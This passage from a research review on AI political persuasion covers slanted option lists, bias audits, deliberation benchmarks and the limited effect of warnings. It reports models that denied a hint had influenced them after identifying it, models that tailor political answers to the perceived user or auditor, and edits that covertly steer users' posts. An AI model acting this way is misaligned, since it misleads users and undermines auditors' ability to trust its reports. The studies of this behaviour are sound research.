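
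*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends the argument to the public as a whole. It argues that AI mostly reinforces people's existing habits, and predicts that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult.

### Why is AI persuasion hard to find?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well outside experiments as in them, the 2026 US midterm elections should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Republicans did badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If Republican ads had caused a late swing, polls would have overestimated Democrats instead. He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored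 above 2 on a six-point scale for how far they spread, and many replied to their own posts because they got no replies from other people.

He attributes the gap to what he calls "easy-mode persuasion". Participants in experiments volunteer their attention, read long messages and tend to trust the source, while canvassers have to stop people from closing the door.

The midterm evidence is weaker than it looks. AI-generated ads lack the advantages of a conversation. Many things decide an election, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. The effect expected from the field evidence is half a point, which is too small to detect in a national result. The texting figures are more convincing because they measure the step that fails.

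But all of these examples involve someone trying to reach people who hadn't asked for information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. These users ask the questions themselves and are somewhat willing to believe the answers. Failed campaigns and unpopular bot accounts are therefore poor evidence about how much a set of options influences a user who requested it.

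### Small shifts across many users

Small effects are worrying mainly because a popular chatbot could have the same effect on many people. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Powers of Political Persuasion* made this argument about AI-written messages, which moved readers by only a few points but could matter across a voting population. Vargiu and Nai similarly point out that political ads shift vote choices by less than one percentage point, which can still matter in a close race.

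Suppose that 100 million voters use chatbots that all favor a higher minimum wage, and that half of them already agree. Among the other half, the chatbots change the minds of 1%, the effect that Kalla found for stealth persuasion, and one in ten of those people also changes their vote. All of these numbers except the 1% are invented.

| Step | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who use chatbots | | 100,000,000 |
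| Those who start on the other side | 50% | 50,000,000 |
| Those who change their view of the policy | 1% | 500,000 |
| Those who change their vote as a result | 10% | 50,000 |

If all 50,000 switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 100,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points, enough to decide only an extremely close election. But half a million people would have changed their minds about a wage law, which is a lot of influence for a company that may not have intended any. If every user instead had one openly persuasive conversation, with an effect of 21 percentage points, the gap would change by 2.1 points under the same assumptions. This result depends far more on how often people have such conversations than on how many people use chatbots.

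One reply to the scale argument is that users have other sources. Vargiu and Nai note that outside an experiment, many contrasting messages compete for attention, and people can ignore any of them. Chatbots can also offset one another. If 70% of the users in the example had chatbots that favored a higher wage and 30% had chatbots that opposed it equally effectively, the net effect would be 40% as large as if all the chatbots favored it. This protection is weaker when most chatbots lean the same way, as they did in the Washington Post's test. It would also weaken if people used chatbots instead of reading several newspapers, since they would then get the rival sources through the same summary.

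Even if people seldom discuss politics with chatbots, the number who do could still be large. If 300 million people used a chatbot each week and 2% of them asked a political question, 6 million would get a political answer every week. They would also be the people most interested in the question, perhaps because they had to vote on it soon.

Repetition could strengthen the scale argument, depending on how influence fades. Suppose a chatbot moves a user 0.3 points each month, and 40% of whatever has built up survives to the next month. The total approaches a limit:

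lasting shift = monthly effect ÷ (1 − share that survives each month) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 points

After a year, the user has moved 0.5 points. Adding up the effects without any fading would give 3.6. In the follow-up survey, 14% of AI's effect remained after several months. If that share of each effect never faded, it would add another 0.5 points every year for as long as the chatbot kept pushing the same way. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether a shift levels off or keeps growing slowly.

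## How can influence through the choice of options be detected?

Kalla could measure the effect of hidden arguments because he had put them into the chatbot himself. A list that makes one wage look moderate may not have been designed to do so, so researchers have to check both whether answers contain missing or lopsided positions and whether users' perceptions and opinions change. A lopsided list may change nobody's mind, and a user may change her mind because of a fact she was glad to learn rather than the selection of options.

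### Which positions are missing?

The simplest audit compares the positions in an answer with the positions people hold. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures for this:

coverage = positions that the model mentions and people hold ÷ all positions that people hold

validity = positions that the model mentions and people hold ÷ all positions that the model mentions

Suppose a survey finds real support for five positions on the minimum wage: abolish it, keep it at $7.25, or raise it to $12, $15 or $25. The high list of $12, $15 and $25 includes three of the five, so its coverage is 60% and its validity is 100%. The low list of $8, $12 and $15 includes only two, because nobody in this survey wants $8. Its coverage is 40% and its validity is 67%.

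Auditors need to measure both coverage and validity because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more options. An answer with ten wages might cover all five positions with a validity of only 50%. Auditors also have to merge paraphrases, or a model could seem to cover more positions by giving the same one twice in different words.

Neither measure shows which way a list leans, though coverage can show that something is missing. A list of $7.25, $12 and $15 scores 60% and 100%, the same as the high list, even though it leaves out the highest wage and the high list leaves out the two lowest positions.

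Matching is easy with dollar amounts but harder with ordinary prose, where someone has to decide whether "a modest increase" means $12. Existing tests handle this in different ways. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which breaks online discussions into single opinions and groups similar ones. A model then judges which groups of opinions an answer expresses.

The benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues measures how well an answer represents particular people. Fu and colleagues used it to test their own model on 60 questions. A judge model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the answer would represent each person who had given an opinion. The benchmark then averaged these scores within each group of like-minded people. This avoids matching one position to another, but it depends on the judge accurately predicting what each person would think of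 the answer. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking such judges against people, particularly on views that may be unfamiliar to the judge.

### Which way does the list lean?

To find the direction of a lean, auditors have to place each option on a political scale. They could start by asking a model the same neutral question many times in different words, since it may not give the same list every time. They would then separate the options and remove any labels, such as "moderate" or "radical". Raters who don't know where an option came from would place it on a scale from −5 (most liberal) to 5 (most conservative). The lean of the list is then:

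lean = average position of the listed options − position of the reference standard

Suppose the raters place three options at −2.5, −1 and 0.5, for an average of −1. If the reference standard is public opinion, and the median person favors a policy at 0, the list leans 1 point to the liberal side.

The raters shouldn't see the whole list, because the range effect would change their ratings. Each rater could instead rate one option per issue. Raters should come equally from both parties, in case liberals and conservatives place the same policy differently. If the ratings of an option have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 raters would give a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

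The reference standard also has to be a policy. Auditors should ask people which wage they want and have the raters place the median answer on the same scale as the listed options. It would be a mistake to compare the list with the median answer to a question about how liberal or conservative people are, because many people who call themselves moderate might favor a wage that raters place at −1.

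The average position of a list of options doesn't show how widely they are spread. Options at −4, 0 and 4 have the same average as options at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, although the first list covers eight times as much of the scale. Auditors should therefore also report the furthest option on each side. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposal for organizing tests of language models, similarly treats a model's central position, the span of its answers and its coverage as separate measures.

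The average also ignores how much space each option gets. If the answer uses 50 words for each of the first two options in the example and 200 for the third, the average weighted by length is only −0.25. Auditors could report both averages, since nobody knows whether readers respond more to the number of options or to the space they take up.

Models would be cheaper raters than people, but they may underestimate the lean. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) found that models' ability to classify news as left, center or right ranged from poor to moderate, and that they tended to put too much in the center. If a model halved every option's distance from zero, it would rate the three options −1.25, −0.5 and 0.25, and the measured lean would shrink from −1 to −0.5. Newer models may do better, and policies may be easier to rate than news articles, but auditors should compare a model's ratings with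 people's before relying on them.

### Where does the word "moderate" fall?

The label needs a separate check because it can lean differently from the list. If the answer calls the option at −1 moderate, the label is 1 point to the liberal side of the median, the same as the list. A list with options at −2, 0 and 2 is balanced, but an answer that called the first one moderate would put the label 2 points to the liberal side. If an answer gave the original list and called the option at 0.5 moderate, the list would lean liberal and the label conservative. A single score for the whole answer could then be near zero and hide both leans.

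Many answers describe an option as moderate in other words, such as "compromise", "middle ground" or "pragmatic". Auditors should decide which words count before they see the results, and also look for words like "fringe" that make an option seem extreme.

### Tests that swap the political side

Developers have mostly published a different kind of audit. In a *paired-prompt* test, a model gets the same request from two opposing political sides, and a grader compares the two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering tasks from persuasive essays to funny stories. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side's position and only bullet points for the other's would score badly. The grader also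 recorded refusals and whether each answer acknowledged opposing views.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, graders from different companies, gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one looked helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

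Scores also depend on what the grader counts as a difference. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired topics such as socialism and capitalism and had a judge look for 38 techniques, including caveats that appear on only one side. GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered to criticize specific doctrines and movements. Leading models scored 25% to 47% for consistent framing. Phan and colleagues tested later models than Anthropic did in 2025, but the stricter rules probably explain most of the gap in scores.

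A low score on the stricter test can reflect real differences between the paired topics as well as bias. Socialism and capitalism, for example, have different histories, so an accurate critic would not write the same things about both.

Phan and colleagues also measured helpfulness, because a model can score well for consistency by being equally evasive with everyone. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to improve on both measures, and its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. The training rewarded answers that a judge placed midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those examples, so it helped determine where the middle was.

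OpenAI tests five versions of each question instead of two. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording, and the set has about 500 questions on 100 topics. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the two newer GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models. When the models showed bias, asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common forms.

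OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 2% of responses were political, up to 0.5% of those could show bias. The test left out answers that rely on web search.

A paired-prompt test can miss a lean that is the same for everyone. A model could write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, yet give anyone who asked what the wage should be a list of options that leaves out lower wages. It would pass the test because it treats both sides identically. OpenAI's neutral questions could reveal the problem, but only if the grader noticed that the lower wages were missing. Rating each option detects this kind of lean more reliably.

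### Neutral until someone pushes

A model can look neutral when nobody reveals a preference and still favor one side in use. Suppose a model is asked to choose between a $12 and a $15 minimum wage, and picks each half the time when users give no hint. When users hint that they prefer $15, it picks $15 80% of the time. When they hint that they prefer $12, it picks $12 only 60% of the time. If equal numbers of users hint each way, the model recommends $15 in 60% of those conversations.

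*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern by asking each question three ways: with no hint, with a hint toward one option, and with a matching hint toward the other. The study tested five families of models on choices about which group of people to save from death, a test of social stereotypes, and everyday dilemmas. A short hint typically made a difference of 12 to 18 percentage points in how often a model chose an option.

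They then looked at the cases where a model showed no detectable preference without a hint. In 44% of those cases on the life-saving task and 39% on the stereotype test, the model was significantly easier to push one way than the other. The figure was 9% for everyday dilemmas, where it is less clear what a neutral answer would be. The method would also work for political questions, but these percentages may not apply to them because none of the tasks involved lists of policies.

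The experiment also shows why auditors can't rely on asking a model whether something influenced it. Some hints backfired, moving the models the opposite way. Blandfort and colleagues asked the models about a sample of these cases afterward. In 78% of those where the backfire was statistically significant, the models identified the hint but denied that it had affected them.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models changed their political answers more for conservatives than for progressives. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. With no information about the person asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. That share rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell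 to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, partly because the models started close to Democrats and had little room to move closer.

OpenAI, however, found that charged liberal questions pulled its models furthest from objectivity. The two studies used different models and prompts, and OpenAI scored distance from neutral, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement. If 0 is neutral and a model starts at −1, a push to −1.5 moves it half a point and takes it further from neutral. A push to 1 moves it two points but leaves it just as far from neutral as before.

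They also suspect that the usual tests partly measure how models respond to auditors. When they asked the models to describe the person behind a typical test question, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test, the models answered that this person wanted the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time. Telling the models that the question came from an academic auditor changed little, perhaps because they were already responding as if it did, or because the information didn't affect their answers. Either way, an audit of option sets should use questions that read like those of real users, and report the results separately for users who reveal different political views.

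### Comparing a chatbot with a deliberative poll

All these audits examine answers, so they can't show how the answers affect people. *DeliberationBench* (2026), by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, measures changes in people's opinions and compares them with the changes seen in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People might agree that this is a fair way to change opinions even if they disagree about which way opinions should change.

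The researchers used the results of four US polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals, of which 29 concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and 36 concerned how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

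In the policy conversations, the models' only special instruction was not to reveal their name or company, so any influence was latent. The conversations lasted 10 minutes on average, and 44% of these participants reported that their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages include movement in either direction and random changes, but views shifted significantly more than in the travel group.

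Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as after deliberation. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, but did not appear in the travel group. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants thought less of GPT-5's answers than of the others'.

The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans an average of 0.31 points closer together on the political proposals, but the gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after people talked to a chatbot, although the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their analysis doesn't confirm this.

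### Does agreement mean that the influence is benign?

A chatbot could match a deliberative poll well and still push people toward one side, so the researchers' interpretation of their results as a sign that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects" is reasonable only as a first impression. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by 1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot changes it by 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, but the chatbot leaves support for every proposal half a point higher than deliberation does. If all three proposals would raise public spending, that is a consistent political push. Comparing the average changes as well as the correlation would reveal it.

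In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an article about the benchmark, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a chatbot could also move people in the same direction as deliberation by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They treat a correlation near or below zero as a cause for concern, but don't want developers to aim for a perfect correlation. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and of how fairly models represent different viewpoints.

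For option sets, the benchmark has a more basic limitation, because the organizers of a deliberative poll also choose which proposals to include. Experts prepare the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues admit that nobody can do either task from a neutral standpoint. Participants report how strongly they support a proposal, such as the article's example of a $20 federal minimum wage, but not where it falls between the extremes. Suppose the people in a deliberative poll came to support $20 after learning about living costs, and a chatbot's users came to support it because the chatbot also mentioned $30. The two changes would match, so the chatbot's influence would count as a good sign under the benchmark.

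Disagreement with the poll isn't always bad either. A chatbot might have accurate information that the people polled lacked, or the facts might have changed since the poll, which is why the researchers left out immigration and several other issues. They advise investigating large differences one at a time, with particular concern for any that benefit the company behind the model. That concern could matter for the 36 proposals about chatbots, some of which address whose perspectives and sources a chatbot should use.

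The similarity between the six models suggests that none of them had an unusual influence. But comparing them with one another would not reveal any positions that all six left out.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary only the range of options in a model's answer and measure the effect on people. This is less certain for shopping, where companies may run such tests without publishing them. Two recent studies have similar designs. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that gave balanced views, always opposed the user or always agreed. Of its 83 participants, 59% changed their opinion after talking to the opposing chatbot and 31% after the balanced one. But the study varied the chatbot's stance, not the set of positions it listed. Rajput and colleagues varied only the options, but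 a model made the decisions in their experiment.

A direct test could use three lists of equal length that all include $12 and $15. The last column shows the range-frequency formula's result for $15, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

| List | Wages | Predicted score for $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended to the left | $12, $15, $20, $25 | 0.28 |
| Extended evenly | $7.25, $12, $15, $20 | 0.64 |
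| Extended to the right | $0, $7.25, $12, $15 | 1.00 |

Each wage would get one factual sentence of about the same length, with no arguments for or against it. The experimenters should also vary the order. Rajput and colleagues found that an added option resembling an existing answer had a larger effect when it came first than last, and people may respond similarly.

Half the participants would also read that $15 is the moderate option. The label should stay on $15 in all three lists, even though $15 is the highest wage in one of them. If the label moved to whichever wage was in the middle, researchers could not separate its effect from the list's effect. If most of the influence comes from the label, developers could remove much of it by dropping the word "moderate". If more comes from the list, they would have to change which positions the model presents.

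The third difference would be the source of the list. Half the participants would learn that it came from a chatbot and half that it came from a human policy researcher. To avoid deceiving participants, the experimenters could have a chatbot and a researcher each produce the same lists. A larger effect for the chatbot would suggest that people treat its choice of options as better evidence of what is reasonable than the researcher's.

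These three differences make 12 versions of the text, and one more group would answer the questions without reading a list. Everyone would place a $15 minimum wage on a scale, name the wage they want and say whether they would vote for a $15 bill. Half would answer the scale question first and half would answer it last, because placing a policy on a scale could itself influence what people want.

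A month later, the researchers would ask the same questions in a survey that seemed unrelated. They should also repeat the experiment on several other issues, since opinion about one familiar proposal may be unusually hard or easy to move.

A second experiment could have a live chatbot work the same lists into its answers, because the effect of a fixed text may not carry over to conversation. The researchers would need to check the transcripts, since the model might add its own options or drop some when a user objects.

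### How many people would it take?

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to find. They usually aim for 80% *power*, which means that if the effect is real, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For a comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

Because the formula squares the effect, finding one half as large takes four times as many people.

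| Effect | Similar in size to | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 SD | Kalla's open conversation (0.36 SD) | 98 |
| 0.14 SD | GPT-4o's history summaries, compared with Wikipedia | 800 |
| 0.10 SD | | 1,570 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 13,600 |

A small experiment could therefore give a misleading answer. Suppose the choice of list changes perceived position by 0.40 SD and people's own opinions by 0.10 SD. With 100 people per group, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the first effect but only an 11% chance of detecting the second. They would probably report that the choice of list changes what looks moderate but not people's own opinions.

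An experiment with 1,570 people for each of the three lists would need 4,710 people, plus the group with no list. Researchers could use the same people to test the label and the source, because half of the readers of every list would see each version. But they would need four times as many people to detect whether the label increases the effect of the list by 0.10 SD.

Asking participants for their opinions in advance would reduce these sample sizes. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is 0.8, the required sample is 36% as large, or about 570 per group for an effect of 0.10 SD. The earlier survey should come at least several days before the experiment, so that people don't repeat their answers or guess what the study is about.

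The follow-up would need the most people. If 40% of a 0.10 SD effect survived for a month, the remaining effect would be 0.04 SD, and detecting it would take about 9,800 people per group without that adjustment. If only 70% of participants returned, researchers would have to start with 14,000 per group.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily reach these numbers by varying the lists in its chatbot's answers, but it would be experimenting on people's political opinions without their consent. Academic researchers would have to recruit volunteers who agreed to use a chatbot that might vary its answers, and wait until afterward to explain what had varied.

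## Do users notice, and do warnings help?

Users could correct for bias in a chatbot's answer if they noticed it. The clearest evidence that they often don't notice comes from experiments with biased writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence as someone types. Warning people about the bias didn't help in those experiments, but some warnings have roughly halved the effect of chatbots that argue for one side in conversation.

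### Biased writing assistants

The idea that a language model could change opinions just by making some views easier to express comes from the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Among people whose assistant argued that social media is good for society, 45% agreed in the later survey, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. That assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the one that argued the opposite shifted them by 0.19.

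Few people noticed the slant, especially when it matched their own view. When the researchers asked whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable, 10% of people whose assistant shared their view said no, compared with 30% of those whose assistant contradicted it. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only about a fifth thought it had influenced their argument.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in Science Advances, with 2,582 participants across both. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. Some wrote unaided. Others used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 and set up to favor testing, which suggested phrases of about 24 words that they could accept by pressing a key.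 A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing and got no suggestions.

On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggested text, and their opinions shifted too. People who reject every suggestion may differ from everyone else, so comparing them with people who wrote unaided is less reliable than the main comparison. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. Those who accepted nothing therefore probably started further from its position, which makes it less likely that their existing views explain the shift.

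The static list of arguments had a weaker effect than the phrases suggested while people were writing. A chatbot's list of wages is more like the static list, so it may also have a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had each person write about one of four issues. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the autocomplete suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. Opinions moved toward the assistant's side on average, while the control group's did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

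The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterward. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation.

Accounts differ on what the warning said. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares it to the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mor Naaman, the senior author, says the researchers told participants the AI was biased. The wording matters because a warning about false claims gives people no reason to distrust a suggestion that is true but one-sided.

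The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from a warning. If it had four equal groups and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.17 points. The experiment would probably have detected the effect of a warning that halved a shift of 0.45 points, but probably not one that cut it by a quarter.

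*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why people miss the influence. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared whenever writers paused, often before they had worked out what they thought. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of looking for their own ideas, and built on the topics it raised. Those topics were more likely to appear in the finished post, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted directly. But writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

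A user who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage before thinking about it is in a similar position. She can reject the chatbot's figures of $12, $15 and $25, but they may be the only ones she considers.

### When a model edits a draft

A model can also change what a user tells other people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 topics, including the minimum wage. The models were instructed to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, but their edits still pushed posts in particular directions, such as toward gun control and against atheism.

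The opinions that models stated when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they edited users' posts. On atheism, the models expressed a favorable opinion but tended to make posts less favorable. Asking a model for its views could therefore fail to reveal how it changes a draft. Because software rated the posts, this study doesn't show how much of the change human readers would notice.

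Small edits could add up as people read one another's posts. In the researchers' mathematical model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of the view she started with and the posts she reads, while the AI moves every post slightly toward its own position. In the simplest version, where everyone gives the same weight to their starting view and has the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by:

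long-run shift = shift from one edit × (1 − s) ÷ [s + (1 − s) × (1 − m)]

Here s is the weight people give to their starting view, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives an edit. Suppose the public starts at 40 on a 100-point scale, the AI's position is 80, and m is 0.9. One round of edits moves the average post from 40 to 44. If s is 0.3, the formula multiplies those 4 points by 0.7 ÷ 0.37 (about 1.9), for a long-run shift of 7.6 points. If s is 0.1, the shift is about 19 points.

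Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on real social networks. When 60% of users relied on the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. The simulations assume that readers take edited posts at face value, and the researchers have not tested the result on a real platform.

Writers seldom correct such changes. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, then edited AI versions until the text reflected their opinions. They changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme, out of 100, when AI was involved. Most writers said they didn't want AI to have that effect.

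The researchers then showed a new sample of 669 writers notices, some of which said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI version or preferred it. Some writers may have known about the problem and accepted it because the prose was clearer. Changing the model worked better than warning the user. When Röttger and colleagues selected drafts that stayed closer to the writer's stance, the distortion shrank, but people were less willing to accept the text.

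### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Several warnings have worked against chatbots that argue with users, but labeling the content as AI-generated made no meaningful difference in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In that study, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that defended a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved toward the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that saw no notice and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent AI label. People probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI.

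A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which gave the position it would defend, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered most, and learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have made people especially suspicious. This group wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice, so the reduction wasn't due to people leaving early.

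A warning can work without revealing the chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A short message warned that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information and "may present information in a biased or selective way". Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable benefit. Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly.

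The 48% reduction was small in absolute terms, averaging about 2 points out of 100. But it fits signs in the experiments by Fisher and colleagues that people who knew more about AI were less affected by partisan chatbots.

People are also harder to persuade when they suspect the source is biased. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed, next to a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds. The message about bias cut persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

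In that experiment, the warning made people less receptive to a correction. It also reduced their trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again. A warning about slanted lists could do similar harm if it led users to dismiss a real proposal they hadn't heard of.

| Study | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased or may mislead | No detectable reduction in the opinion shift |
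| Röttger and colleagues | AI may change how readers see you | No reliable change in editing or preference |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | No meaningful reduction in persuasion |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot has these instructions to persuade you | Persuasion fell by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models can have motives and select information | Opinion change fell by 48% |
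| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Persuasion fell by 28% |

### Why did some warnings fail?

The successful messages worked better than the AI label partly because they gave people a reason to question the chatbot's motives or political loyalties, whereas people already knew what the label disclosed. The direction of a bias may also matter. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings about the opposing party worked significantly better than a message about bias in no particular direction. However, the latter message also said that AI companies try to correct the problem, which may have reassured people.

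The content of the warning can't explain everything, particularly if Naaman is right that participants in the Science Advances experiment learned that the assistant was biased. Its biased suggestions continued their own sentences, so they had no opponent to argue against, and they may have treated what they wrote as evidence of what they believed. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade her can instead look for a flaw in its next claim. People who got the strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias responded this way, writing more and arguing more.

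Timing may also have contributed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept a banner on the screen throughout the conversation, whereas Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned participants before or after the writing task. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning might work only if it appears next to the biased suggestion.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others thought they were talking to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were easier to persuade. Many believed that an AI's position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in trying to change it.

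Arguing back protects an opinion because it makes people think of more reasons to hold it. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could change its mind or when they had the goal of persuading their partner, and in both cases the AI lost some of its persuasive advantage. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human, so the advantage may depend on the topic.

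An AI can often be persuaded, even if users believe it can't. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues organized, GPT-4o's position moved further than the users' opinions did. A chatbot could truthfully tell users that its answers may change if they object, which might encourage them to argue. But if it then agreed with everything they said, they would lose the benefit of an opposing view.

A list of three wages gives users little to argue with. When Tomaino replaced the conversation with a message that people couldn't reply to, the AI was no more persuasive than a supposed human. Warnings that work by making people argue may therefore be less effective against a slanted list, because the user has to notice that an option is missing.

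### Remedies for a slanted list

A general warning that a list may be selective doesn't tell users how to correct for it. Someone who reads the high list of $12, $15 and $25 can't tell whether the missing proposals are lower or higher, so she might adjust in the wrong direction. The range-frequency formula gives $15 a score of 0.37 on that list, which would rise to 0.68 if the chatbot added the current $7.25 and abolition of the minimum wage. Telling her which positions are missing would help her more than a general warning.

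A chatbot could state how it chose the options, for instance that they come from bills now before Congress. In the closest test, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, but they studied open persuasion. If a list leans because of the model's training text, there may be no instruction to disclose. Even if there is one, disclosing it would help only people who had treated the list as evidence of what others consider reasonable.

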